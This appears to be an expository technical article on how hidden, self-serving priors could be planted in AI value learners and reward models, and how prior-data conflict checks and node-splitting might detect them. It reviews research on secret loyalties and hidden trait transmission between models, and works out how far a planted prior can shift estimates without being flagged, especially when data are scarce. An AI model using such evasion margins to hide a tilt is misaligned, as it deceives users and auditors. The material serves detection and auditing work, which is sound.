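# Detecting self-serving priors planted in AI value learning

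## Value learning and what it means to plant a prior

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to build systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements. The alternative is to write the goal down by hand, which works in chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, but in few places outside games. As a warning, Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, retells the story of King Midas, who gets exactly the wish he specified and loses his food and his daughter as a result. A value learner is meant to avoid this by treating the goal as unknown and collecting evidence about it.

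Every value learner combines evidence with starting assumptions about what people probably value and how those values show up in what they do. If somebody secretly biases one of those assumptions to favour a company, a government or the AI system itself, the learner can reach a biased conclusion even from untampered evidence. Finding out whether the learner, or the people who check it, can detect the bias takes both statistics and experiments. Nobody seems to have published the direct experiment, in which a researcher plants such an assumption in a value learner and then runs the standard statistical checks on it. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from analogous cases.

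### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

What the learner usually infers is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions and so represents what someone values. Nobody can observe a reward function directly, so the learner works backwards from conduct. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cast this as a problem of updating probabilities. The learner begins with a prior, the probabilities it gives to each candidate reward function before it sees the data. It then needs a likelihood, which is how probable the observed behaviour would be under each candidate. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result into a posterior, the probabilities after the data are in:

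P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour)

Here R stands for one candidate reward function. To compute the likelihood, the learner needs a human model, which is an assumption about how people's values produce their behaviour, including their mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person tries to maximise total reward over time and does not change their way of acting partway through. In their model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with the long-run reward it brings, and a single parameter sets how skilled the learner assumes the person is. With a high setting, the learner treats almost every action as deliberate, while with a low one it attributes much of the behaviour to noise. Other human models fit the same framework. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each one just produces a different likelihood.

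Priors matter in value learning because behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with only four situations in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour. They also suggest several priors, all reasonable uses of background knowledge: a flat one for a learner with none, one concentrated around zero for problems where most situations carry no reward, and, for adventure games, one that links the rewards of neighbouring situations.

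One of their theorems shows that an older algorithm that mentions no prior gives the same answer as a Bayesian learner that starts from a particular zero-centred prior and reports the single most probable reward function. The result assumes that the person acts optimally and that the learner sees their complete policy. A learner can therefore have a prior that nobody wrote down, so anyone looking for a planted prior has to search beyond the file where priors are supposed to be.

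### A shopping assistant

Suppose an online vendor sells its own brand alongside rivals' goods and runs an assistant that recommends products. The assistant must estimate m, the extra price, in percentage points, that users would pay for the vendor's own product over an equivalent rival. In its human model, a user picks the vendor's product with probability σ(0.2 × (m − d)) when it costs d points more than the rival. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. At equal prices, a user with m = 6 would choose the vendor's product about 77% of the time, and a user with m = 0 half the time.

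The assistant records 100 choices at equal prices, and they split 50–50. The best estimate of m from those choices is 0, with a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error) of 1 point. But somebody has given the assistant a prior centred on 6, also with a spread of 1 point. When both are roughly bell-shaped, the centre of the posterior is the average of their centres, weighted by precision. The weights are equal here, so the assistant concludes that m is about 3.

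No user's choice supports that figure. The posterior's spread is only about 0.7 points, so the assistant is more certain of 3 than it would be of 0 from the choices alone. Bayes' rule uses the same arithmetic whether its two sources agree or contradict each other, and no step in it flags a contradiction.

Raising an alarm requires a separate calculation, usually based on a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a stated assumption were true. If users would pay 6 points extra, an even split in 100 choices would be about six standard errors from the expected result, with a p-value of a few in a billion. A fair test of the prior must also allow for the prior's spread. Checks for prior-data conflict, in which a prior puts most of its probability on values that the data make implausible, are designed to do this.

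More data weaken this kind of tilt. After 10,000 evenly split choices, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the posterior to about 0.06, which is harmless. To keep the posterior near 6 despite that much evidence, whoever set the prior would have to make it extremely narrow. Anyone who reads the settings should find such near-certainty about an obscure commercial quantity strange.

### Reward models

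Developers of language models often use a rougher method. They build a reward model, trained on people's comparisons of responses to predict which response they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer adds a small layer to an existing language model so that it outputs a single score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the one a person chose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that the chosen response wins is σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), and training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains a language model to write responses that score well.

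This is the same human model as the shopping assistant's, with scores in place of prices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that comparisons, demonstrations, a shove that corrects a robot's arm, a spoken instruction and a press of the off switch can all be treated as a choice from a set of options. The probability of each option grows exponentially with its reward, and a parameter β sets how rational the person is assumed to be. Bradley-Terry is the case with two options.

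The recipe has no explicit prior P(R) to inspect, because training maximises only the likelihood. Any leanings the reward model has before it is trained on comparisons come from the language model it is built on.

### Where a tilt can enter

The most obvious place to plant a self-serving bias is the prior over what people value, as with the assistant's 6. This prior is stated explicitly, so a checker can compare it with the data, and enough data will usually reduce the bias's effect.

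A tilt in the human model behaves differently. Suppose the assistant has a flat prior over m but assumes that the page layout puts users off the vendor's brand by an amount worth 6 points. An even split in choices then implies that users would pay 6 points extra if the layout were neutral. The posterior settles on 6, and another 10,000 evenly split choices only make the assistant more certain, because the prior and the data do not conflict. The assumption also isn't obviously unreasonable, since layouts do sway shoppers.

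Honest errors of this kind are easy to make. In a post on the pitfalls of inferring values from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A learner that assumed Alice acts optimally, apart from random noise, was very confident after six days that she did not care about the task. A second learner, whose model of humans allowed for procrastination, never reached that conclusion from the same behaviour. They also describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed infers a taste for walking.

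Van Roy describes a related confusion between what people want for its own sake and what they want as a step towards something else. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's comparisons of short clips, and the agent trained on it climbed the ladder and stopped at the top. A shopper who picks the vendor's brand because it arrives sooner poses the same problem, because the premium is for the faster delivery, not the brand. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot in general separate a person's values from the way they plan, and a planter can use that ambiguity to hide a self-serving prior.

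The remaining place to plant a prior is in the data or starting weights of a language model. Starting weights can bias a reward model without anyone intending it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 54 prompts, the Llama-based models leaned towards words about individual achievement and the Gemma-based ones towards words about relationships.

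The team then trained its own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed with training, but in a run on about 77,000 comparisons it stopped narrowing a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two families close together, and models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from them after that much training. A pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap, possibly because their method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

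It is tempting to call those starting weights a prior, and the textbook does describe the pretrained model as a "strong prior". The word is an analogy. The nearest thing to a formula comes from the later stage, in which the developer trains a language model to score well while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this amounts to an approximate Bayesian update. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the result as

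π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

where π₀ is the original language model, r the reward, λ the strength of the penalty and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The algebra is Bayes' rule, but π₀ is a distribution over texts. It gives the probability of a sentence, not the probability that users would pay 6 points more for a house brand. For the starting weights of the reward model itself there is not even this much. They resemble a prior in that they shape the answer before any comparisons arrive and fade, sometimes, as comparisons accumulate. A statistical check that needs the prior as an explicit distribution cannot run on them as they stand.

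Strictly speaking, tampered preference data are false evidence rather than a prior. After training, however, they act like a prior, because the learner starts the next batch with whatever it learned from the tampered one.

### Who might plant one

A developer can reach all of these places. The vendor in the example writes the assistant's prior, chooses its human model and picks the underlying language model. A data supplier controls only the comparisons or texts it sells, but it may be harder to monitor.

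An earlier AI system could also plant a prior, because developers now use models to generate training data for their successors. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to prefer owls and had it write nothing but sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the researchers showed a model the sequences without training it on them, its preferences did not change, which suggests that a checker will not find the preference by reading the data.

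The effect appeared only when both models shared the same or a closely matched starting point, and in open-weight models preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect arises in fewer settings than it first seemed. A liking for owls is a trait of the model, not a belief about what people want, so applying the result to value learners is another analogy.

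A prior is planted when someone sets it intentionally and conceals having done so. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* applies the same two criteria to a wider problem. It says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has told the people affected. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists a hostile state and an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries. By this standard, the leanings of Llama and Gemma are not planted, and neither is a preference that one model passes to another by accident. An analyst who sets the assistant's prior to 6 because of an out-of-date market survey has not planted a prior either, since the mistake is honest.

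If the vendor instead discloses that its assistant assumes a 6-point premium, users can discount that assumption, and so can a well-designed learner. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, written with certain situations in mind. In the paper's example, the designer thought about grass and dirt paths but forgot lava, and a robot that reasons this way avoids the lava. The same treatment could work for a disclosed premium, because the learner can take its source and motive into account, but not for one presented as neutral background knowledge.

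The number is 6 in all these cases. Statistics can show that it conflicts with users' choices, but not whether it came from a planter, a careless analyst or an old survey. Determining the source takes other evidence, such as records of who set the value, what they disclosed and who gained.

### What would count as noticing

For the assistant, noticing the prior means that a check with a known false-alarm rate flags the assumed 6-point premium as inconsistent with the rest of the evidence and traces the inconsistency to that assumption. An accurate estimate is not enough, because 10,000 choices can outweigh the prior without anyone detecting it. The same prior will then apply at full strength in the next product category, where the assistant has seen only a handful of purchases.

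The learner can notice a planted prior itself if its designers kept the prior separate from the data and built in a comparison of the two. But it will interpret that comparison using its own model of humans, so a bias in that model can disable the check as well as distort the estimate. The developer's staff can read the settings and the code, but they are unreliable sources when the developer planted the prior. Outside examiners can audit a trained model for undisclosed behaviour or goals, but what they can find depends on their access. For instance, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority and looked for a score that would recover those words. The best score compared the altered model with the original, so an auditor who has only the altered model cannot compute it.

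"The rest of the evidence" means everything that bears on m apart from the suspect assumption. It includes users' choices at other price gaps, their typed requests for the cheapest option, the recommended items they swap out, and when they turn the assistant off. Jeon and colleagues' scheme treats each of these as a separate observation of the same reward. The evidence also includes the assistant's other assumptions. If its priors for forty rival brands are all near 0, a prior of 6 for the house brand is an outlier even before anyone has bought anything.

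Interpreting any of this evidence requires a model of the human, including an assumption about which options the person was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get those options wrong when it cannot observe them. For example, a user who paid extra for the house brand may never have seen the cheaper rival. If the learner assumes the rival was on the screen, it will treat the purchase as evidence that the user is willing to pay more for the house brand. In this example, the vendor decides what appears on the screen.

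## Testing whether a prior conflicts with the data

With 100 evenly split choices and a prior centred on 6, the shopping assistant estimated a premium of about 3 points, and applying Bayes' rule did not reveal that the prior and the data disagreed. Statisticians have had a separate test for this since 1980. Before trusting a posterior, they work out what data the prior and the likelihood together predict, then check how far the real data differ from that prediction.

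### Predicting the data from the prior

The prior predictive distribution describes the data expected under the prior. A programmer can estimate it by drawing a premium from the assistant's prior, say 5.3 points, simulating 100 users with that premium choosing at equal prices, and counting how many pick the house brand. Over thousands of repetitions, each with a new draw, the counts centre on about 77, and about 95% of them lie between 66 and 87. The assistant's real users picked the house brand 50 times, which is below that range.

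As a formula,

p(data) = ∫ P(data | m) P(m) dm

where m is the premium. The same quantity sits in the denominator of Bayes' rule, where most analysts treat it as a constant that makes the posterior sum to one. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, gave it a purpose of its own. He described scientific learning as an alternation between estimation and criticism and split the Bayesian model to match. The posterior is for estimating, and the predictive distribution is for criticising the assumptions behind the estimate.

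Box's check is the probability, under the predictive distribution, of drawing data no more probable than the data observed. If that probability is very small, the posterior describes the parameters of a model "of questionable relevance" (Bailey and Box, 1980, *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*).

Bailey and Box's worked example shows that a vague prior can pass the check even when the data fall far from its expected value. An analyst expects an average of 2, and ten observations then average 4.20. The prior had a standard deviation of about 2.2, so it allowed for averages like that, and the test statistic is 0.986, well short of a surprising value. Bailey and Box took the example from a textbook that printed only the average and variance of the ten observations. Those two numbers are enough to test the prior, but testing whether the observations follow a bell curve requires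 the individual values. An auditor who receives only these summaries from a vendor can likewise test the prior but not the bell-curve assumption.

### Separating the prior from the human model

Box's check can fail badly when applied to a complete dataset. Suppose all 100 users had picked the house brand. The assistant's prior implies a count of about 77, and under it a count of 100 has a probability of about 2 in a billion. But if the analyst feeds in the full ordered record of choices, the check returns a p-value of 1. This happens because every particular sequence of 100 choices is extremely improbable, and none is more probable than an unbroken run of house-brand picks. Similarly, a coin heavily biased toward heads is more likely to land all heads than to produce any one specific sequence that includes tails.

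Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, fixed this problem by restricting the check to a minimal sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data that the likelihood depends on, and a minimal one keeps nothing else. For the assistant's equal-price choices, it is the number of house-brand picks. The order of the picks can reveal problems with the assumptions behind the likelihood, but not with the prior. If the first 50 users all chose the house brand and the next 50 all chose the rival, the analyst should doubt that the choices were independent or that the premium stayed constant.

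Two theorems support restricting the check to a sufficient statistic. By Theorem 1, once that statistic is fixed, the remaining detail in the data has the same predictive distribution under every prior. That detail is therefore not evidence for or against any prior, and leaving it out loses no information about the prior's fit. Theorem 2 covers the extreme case in which the data are possible only under parameter values to which the prior gives no probability. The observed statistic is then impossible under the prior predictive distribution, so the check is certain to detect the conflict.

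The joint distribution of parameters and data then factors into separate pieces, each with its own use:

P(parameters, data) = P(data | T) × P(T) × P(parameters | T)

T is the minimal sufficient statistic. An analyst tests the likelihood with P(data | T), tests the prior with P(T), and draws conclusions from the posterior, P(parameters | T).

The likelihood has to be tested before the prior. If no premium would make the users' choices plausible, it doesn't matter whether the prior favours the right premiums. Enough data will also eventually outweigh a bad prior but won't correct a wrong likelihood. Evans (2007), in a published *Comment*, adds that the logic of Box's original comparison is odd, because nobody believes that the data came from the prior predictive distribution. The analyst claims that they came from one member of the sampling model, and that claim should be tested first. In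 a value learner, the sampling model is the human model, so its assumptions about mistakes, layouts and available options must all pass testing before a conflict can be blamed on the prior.

Evans and Moshonov illustrate the check with ten trials that each succeed or fail. The prior on the success rate is Beta(5, 20), which has a mean of 0.2 and is about as informative as 25 earlier trials with 5 successes. They simulated ten trials with a true rate of 0.9 and got nine successes. The prior predictive probability of nine or ten successes is 0.000117, which indicates a clear conflict. With a true rate of 0.25, they got one success and reported a p-value of 0.737. By their definition it should be 1, because one success is the most probable outcome under this prior. The printed figure seems to leave out that outcome's probability of 0.263, but neither value indicates a conflict.

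After nine successes in ten trials, the most probable success rate under the posterior is 0.39, less than half the observed rate of 0.9. Evans and Moshonov also work out when an analyst could safely ignore such a conflict. With this prior and n trials, the most probable rate can differ from the observed rate by at most 23/(23 + n). An analyst who can tolerate a difference of 0.05 therefore needs 438 trials, whatever their results.

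The check also depends on the rule for stopping data collection. Take a uniform prior on the chance that a user picks the house brand. If the assistant records exactly 100 choices, every count of house-brand picks is equally probable in advance, so no result can conflict with the prior. If it instead records choices until the first house-brand pick, and 99 users choose the rival before that happens, the p-value is 0.01. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior from those 100 choices under either stopping rule. Evans and Moshonov attribute the difference to the second procedure, which requires a chance above zero, while a uniform prior puts probability on every interval next to zero. A checker therefore needs to know the stopping rule, which the vendor usually sets, as well as the choices.

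When a prior covers several quantities, an overall check can understate a fault in one of them. In another example from Evans and Moshonov, 20 observations come from a distribution with mean 0, while the prior expects a mean near 50 and is reasonable about the spread. A check of the spread gives a p-value of 0.478, which is no sign of conflict, and a simple check of the mean gives 0.0021. When Evans and Moshonov first condition on the observed spread, the p-value for the mean is zero to seven decimal places. The simple check hid most of the conflict because it allowed for very large spreads, which the data had already ruled out.

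### Why more data may never expose a tilted prior

For an average of n measurements with unit variance and a bell-shaped prior, the p-value of Evans and Moshonov's check is

p = 2(1 − Φ(|average − prior mean| / √(prior variance + 1/n)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The square root contains both the uncertainty in the data and the spread of the prior. This is the allowance that was missing from the six-standard-error comparison for the assistant, which tested a premium of exactly 6. With the allowance, 100 evenly split choices lie 4.24 standard deviations from the prior's prediction, and the p-value rises from a few in a billion to about 0.00002. The assistant's prior still fails easily.

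As n grows, 1/n vanishes and the average settles on the true value, so the p-value converges to

2(1 − Φ(|true value − prior mean| / prior standard deviation))

and stays there. Suppose users would pay no premium and the planter had centred the prior on 1.5 with a spread of 1. After 100 choices the expected p-value is about 0.29. After a million it is about 0.13, and it will never fall below that. A prior whose bulk includes the truth passes this check however much data arrives, even if somebody chose its centre dishonestly.

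In an ordinary significance test, enough data will reject any false hypothesis. This check instead tests whether the true premium is a typical draw from the prior, and there is only one true premium. Observing more choices measures that draw more precisely but does not add further draws. If the premium turns out to be exactly 0, the checker learns that a single draw landed 1.5 standard deviations from the prior's centre, which often happens with honest priors.

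Englert, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Checking the Model and the Prior for the Constrained Multinomial*, proved that the result also holds for data that fall into any number of categories, provided the prior's density is bounded, almost everywhere continuous and nowhere flat. The p-value converges to the total prior probability of all values that are no more plausible under the prior than the true one. They also ran the check on counts of 363 flies from 18 species. A prior that kept every species' share between 1/450 and one half passed with a p-value of 0.36. A prior that put virtually all its probability on no species exceeding 20% failed with an estimated p-value of 0; the most common species made up 40% of the sample.

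### Measuring how far beliefs move

A minimal sufficient statistic is easy to find for coin flips and bell curves, but much harder to find for a combination of someone's purchases, typed requests and cancelled orders. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, avoid the need for one by measuring how far the data move the learner's posterior from its prior. Their main measure, which is zero when the data change nothing, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of posterior density to prior density, averaged over the posterior.

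A vague prior should change a lot when updated on data, so a large divergence between prior and posterior is not suspicious in itself. Nott and colleagues therefore calibrate the divergence by simulating many datasets from the prior predictive distribution, computing a posterior and a divergence for each, and reporting the share of simulated divergences at least as large as the real one. A small share means that the data changed the learner's conclusions more than expected under its own prior. The divergence depends on the data only through the posterior, so it is unaffected by anything a sufficient statistic would discard.

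When the prior and data are both bell-shaped, the divergence check gives the same p-value as Evans and Moshonov's check, because both rank datasets by the squared distance between the estimate and the prior's centre. For counts of successes, the two checks can differ. One version of the divergence check uses the largest ratio of posterior to prior density, and under a uniform prior it treats counts at either extreme as the most surprising. With 100 trials and no successes, it gives a p-value of 2/101, or about 0.02, while Evans and Moshonov's check gives 1. Nott and colleagues concede that this looks strange and attribute it to a link between their check and the Jeffreys prior, a standard "uninformative" prior that for success rates favours values near 0 and 1. Someone auditing a value learner with this version could flag a prior that favours nobody.

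They tried the Kullback-Leibler version on deaths from stomach cancer among men aged 45 to 64 in the 20 largest cities in Missouri. Three priors, identical except for their centres, put the typical death rate at about 8, 6 and 4.5 per 10,000, and their p-values were 0.58, 0.25 and 0.03. Each p-value required a thousand simulated datasets and a new posterior for each dataset, which was feasible only because they approximated the posteriors. That much computation would be a serious obstacle for a learner with a large neural network instead of two parameters.

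In their second application, Nott and colleagues used data from a public inquiry into the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where children were dying at an unusually high rate after complex heart surgery before 1995. The inquiry compared Bristol with 11 other hospitals. Nott and colleagues gave each hospital its own effect, drawn from a common distribution, and tested whether any effect conflicted with that distribution. Bristol's p-value was 0.010, and no other hospital's was below 0.17. The common distribution had been estimated partly from Bristol's own data, and when they left those data out, Bristol's p-value fell to 0.002. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, a 2025 paper, also recommends separating the data used to make a prediction from the data used to test it, because the p-values are otherwise invalid. It warns that the repeated fitting can take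 a lot of computation.

### How large a shift can pass unnoticed

A check that fails to flag some tilted priors may still be useful if those priors do little harm. When all the distributions are normal, there is a simple bound on that harm. The bound is an original derivation, not a published result, but it takes only a few lines.

Let y be the premium estimated from users' choices alone and s its standard error. Let the prior have centre μ and spread τ. The conflict score is the distance between the two in units of their combined spread:

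z = (y − μ) / √(s² + τ²)

Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a software package for checking priors in clinical trials, uses the same score, with a default threshold of 5%. At that level a prior passes if z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The prior, meanwhile, moves the posterior mean away from y by

shift = (μ − y) × s² / (s² + τ²)

Replacing the distance between μ and y with z gives

|shift| = |z| × s × s/√(s² + τ²)

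The last fraction is less than 1, so the shift is always smaller than |z| × s. **A prior that passes at the 5% level therefore moves the estimate by less than 1.96 standard errors.** After 100 choices at equal prices, when s is 1, a planter can gain just under 2 points without setting off the check. After 10,000 choices, the limit is 0.2 points.

However, the limit is measured in standard errors, which are large when data are scarce. In each of the following cases, users' choices indicate a premium of 0 and the prior is centred on 6.

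| Evidence and prior | s | τ | Size of score | p-value | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 choices, confident prior | 1 | 1 | 4.24 | 0.00002 | 3.00 |
| 100 choices, vague prior | 1 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| About 3 choices, confident prior | 6 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 5.84 |

With 100 choices and a confident prior, the assistant is badly wrong and the check catches it. With a vague prior instead, the prior passes, as it should, because it has almost no effect. The dangerous case is a confident prior with only a few choices. It gets the same score as the vague prior, because swapping s and τ leaves the score unchanged, so it also passes, but the assistant now estimates a premium of 5.84 points. The divergence check misses the problem too, because it measures how far the data moved the estimate, and the posterior mean moved by only 0.16 points.

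Bell curves are a rough approximation for so few choices, but exact counting agrees with them. If four users split two and two, the exact p-value under the confident prior is about 0.24. The prior passes the test until the assistant has seen about a dozen evenly split choices, when it still reports a premium of more than 5 points. The assistant starts with this little data in every new product category, and the vendor decides how many categories to open and when.

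A planter who expects plenty of data later has less freedom. Shifting the estimate by the full 1.96 standard errors requires an extremely narrow prior, and a narrow prior in the wrong place fails the test as soon as more choices arrive. To keep passing indefinitely, a prior's centre must stay within 1.96 of its own standard deviations of the truth. If the current estimate is close to the truth, such a prior can shift it by at most 0.98 standard errors, half the full amount, and does so when its standard deviation equals s.

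Passing the check in a small sample is thus weak evidence that a prior is honest. Penn similarly notes that conflict checks in clinical trials usually lack the statistical power for a yes-or-no verdict. He suggests also reporting the p-value as bits of surprise, −log₂(p), to give readers a continuous scale. For the assistant's confident prior, the surprise is about 15 bits after 100 choices and fewer than 2 after three. Running more diagnostics on the same data adds little evidence. The package computes five, but Penn notes that all of them are functions of the distance between prior and data relative to their spreads.

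Repetition across product categories adds power. If forty categories each have about three choices and the same planted prior, the individual scores will average about 0.99, all leaning the same way. If the categories are also independent, a checker who adds the scores and divides by √40 can expect a combined score of about 6.2. This works because the checker is looking for a tilt in one suspected direction, toward the vendor.

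The bound covers only one quantity with a bell-shaped distribution at a time. It measures how far the prior shifts the estimate from what the data alone would give, and the accuracy of that data-only estimate depends on the human model used to produce it. At the 5% level, about two of the forty priors would fail by chance even if all of them were honest and well calibrated.

### Whether a sincere prior needs checking

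Some Bayesians reject testing a prior against the data. On their view, a prior is what someone believes, and Bayes' rule already determines how to respond to surprising data. A person who believed in a 6-point premium and then sees an even split should move to 3, and the surprise is no reason to disown the original belief. Evans reports the stronger charge that such checks make an analyst incoherent, meaning that the analyst's probabilities no longer form one consistent set of beliefs. Someone who rewrites a prior after seeing the data and then updates the new prior on the same data has counted the evidence twice.

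Evans and Moshonov answer that a conflict is worth knowing about, especially when other people will rely on the results, and that whether to abandon the prior is a separate decision. Evans adds that the prior and the sampling model are both subjective choices, and that the data, if properly collected, are the only objective thing to test them against. Evans and Zheng (2026) repeat the argument in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* and observe that a defective prior is much easier to replace than a defective model.

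In a more basic reply, Box (1982) granted that Bayes' rule "completely solves the problem of estimation", but argued that it can't be used to judge the model as a whole because every conclusion it gives is conditional on the model. To judge the model, an analyst has to ask how often data like these would turn up in repeated sampling if the model were right.

The objection is much weaker when the prior may have been planted, because it assumes that the person updating the belief is the person who holds it. The assistant's users and auditors never held the vendor's belief in a 6-point premium, so they have no obligation to stay consistent with it. They also can't assume the belief is sincere, since someone who planted the prior would claim to be sincere too.

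The statistician Andrew Gelman accepts the need for checks but objects to the name. In *It's not "prior-data conflict"*, he gives an example much like the assistant's, in which a prior and data ten standard deviations apart produce a posterior halfway between them "with no red flags". He says something has clearly gone wrong, but argues that data can contradict a prior only through a model that connects them to the quantity of interest. The conflict is therefore between a prior model and a data model, and either could be wrong.

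A real example is the "Mississippi miracle", a sharp rise in the state's fourth-grade reading scores after a change in education policy. The sceptical prior treats it as another case like the earlier test-score miracles that turned out to be artefacts. The favourable reading assumes that the scores are unbiased and would have stayed roughly flat without the policy. This reading is open to question because the number of third-graders held back affects who sat the fourth-grade test.

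Evans and Moshonov's procedure already meets part of this objection. They define prior-data conflict relative to a sampling model and look for it only after that model has passed its own tests. However, they would disagree with Gelman about which check to use. He says a posterior predictive check would flag his example. Such a check simulates new data from the posterior, which already reflects the observed data, so it tends to understate the conflict. For the assistant with 100 choices, the posterior predictive p-value is about 0.014, compared with 0.00002 from the prior predictive check.

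The rest of the objection is still valid, and it matters more for planted assumptions than for those made in good faith. Under the tilted layout assumption from the earlier example, an even split no longer conflicts with a 6-point premium. Testing the human model first does not reveal the planted assumption. The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the premium and the layout effect, so no number of choices on that page can separate the two.

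## Finding which source of evidence is out of line

Typed requests might separate the premium from the layout effect, because a user who types "cheapest dish soap" has not seen the layout yet. If typed requests point to a premium of 0 and the assistant's other evidence points to 6, something is wrong, and comparing the sources can help find it.

Some value learners already combine several sources of evidence. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and Palan (2020) described a robot that forms an initial belief from people's demonstrations, then refines it by asking them to compare options. The combined belief doesn't show whether the two sources agreed.

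Sources of evidence about a person's preferences often disagree. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A learner may confidently infer that she prefers toast if it relies on her words, or cake if it relies on her choices. At least one of these inferences is wrong, but it is unclear which. Multiplying the two likelihoods doesn't help, because every candidate reward function is then very improbable under one source or the other, and rescaling the product is likely to give a meaningless result.

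### Splitting a model at one quantity

Epidemiologists often estimate things they can't observe, such as the number of undiagnosed infections, from a dozen imperfect studies. In *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013) describe node-splitting, a general way to find disagreements among such studies. The method treats the model as a network of quantities (the nodes), with arrows showing which depend on which.

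The checker picks one quantity and makes two copies of it. One copy learns only from the source under suspicion, and the other learns from everything else. If a copy has no prior of its own, the checker gives it a deliberately neutral one, so that its posterior reflects the data alone. The checker then draws many values from each posterior, subtracts one from the other to get a difference δ, and computes

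conflict p-value = 2 × min{P(δ > 0), P(δ < 0)}

A small value means that the two copies give different estimates. The checker can also split several quantities at once. If the differences between copies are roughly normally distributed, a weighted sum of their squares follows a chi-square distribution when there is no conflict, so the checker can test all the quantities together.

In one application, Presanis and colleagues combined 12 sources of data on HIV among women at prenatal clinics. Two sources clearly conflicted with the rest. One estimated the share of women who injected drugs (12 of 882), and the other estimated the prevalence of HIV among such women (10 of 473). In the model's equations, the remaining sources constrain almost only the product of those two figures, so an error in either source would make both look out of line.

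A second application, to the 2009 influenza pandemic in England, is a reason not to check a value learner only by how well it predicts behaviour. In the combined model, the conflict showed up as an implausibly low estimate of the share of infections that cause symptoms, despite an informative prior, and not as a poor fit to the data. Splitting the model exposed the conflict in children. In adults, the estimates from one side of the split were too uncertain to show a conflict.

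### Four sources in the shopping assistant

The node-splitting calculation is easy to apply to a value learner. Suppose the assistant has four sources of evidence about the house-brand premium: what users say in a survey, what they choose, how they correct its recommendations, and an injected prior. Each has a standard error of 1 point, and their errors are independent. Pooling all four gives a premium of 1.5 points. Splitting off each source in turn gives the following results.

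| Source | Its own estimate | Estimate from the other three | Size of score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | 1 | 1.67 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Choices | 0 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 0.08 |
| Corrections | −1 | 2.33 | 2.89 | 0.004 |
| Injected prior | 6 | 0.00 | 5.20 | 0.0000002 |

The prior conflicts most with the other sources, but the corrections also fail the test because the sources they are compared with include the prior. If the checker sets the prior aside and compares the corrections with the other two sources, the p-value rises to 0.22. It is therefore better to set aside the source with the largest conflict and retest the rest than to discard every source that fails.

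Node-splitting measures only the difference between sources, so the scores would be exactly the same if the prior were right and the other three sources were all wrong by about 6 points. Concluding that the prior is wrong requires the further assumption that three independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. For this reason, Presanis and colleagues describe their method as a way to find where the model needs more analysis.

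### Aiming the check at a suspected tilt

Node-splitting looks for any difference at the chosen quantity. A checker who suspects a particular tilt can look for that instead, using a score check. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, place the original prior in a larger family by adding a parameter γ that changes it in a chosen way, such as sliding its centre or thickening its tails. The check measures how quickly the data would become more probable as γ moves away from γ₀, the value that gives the original prior:

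S = d/dγ log P(data | γ), evaluated at γ = γ₀

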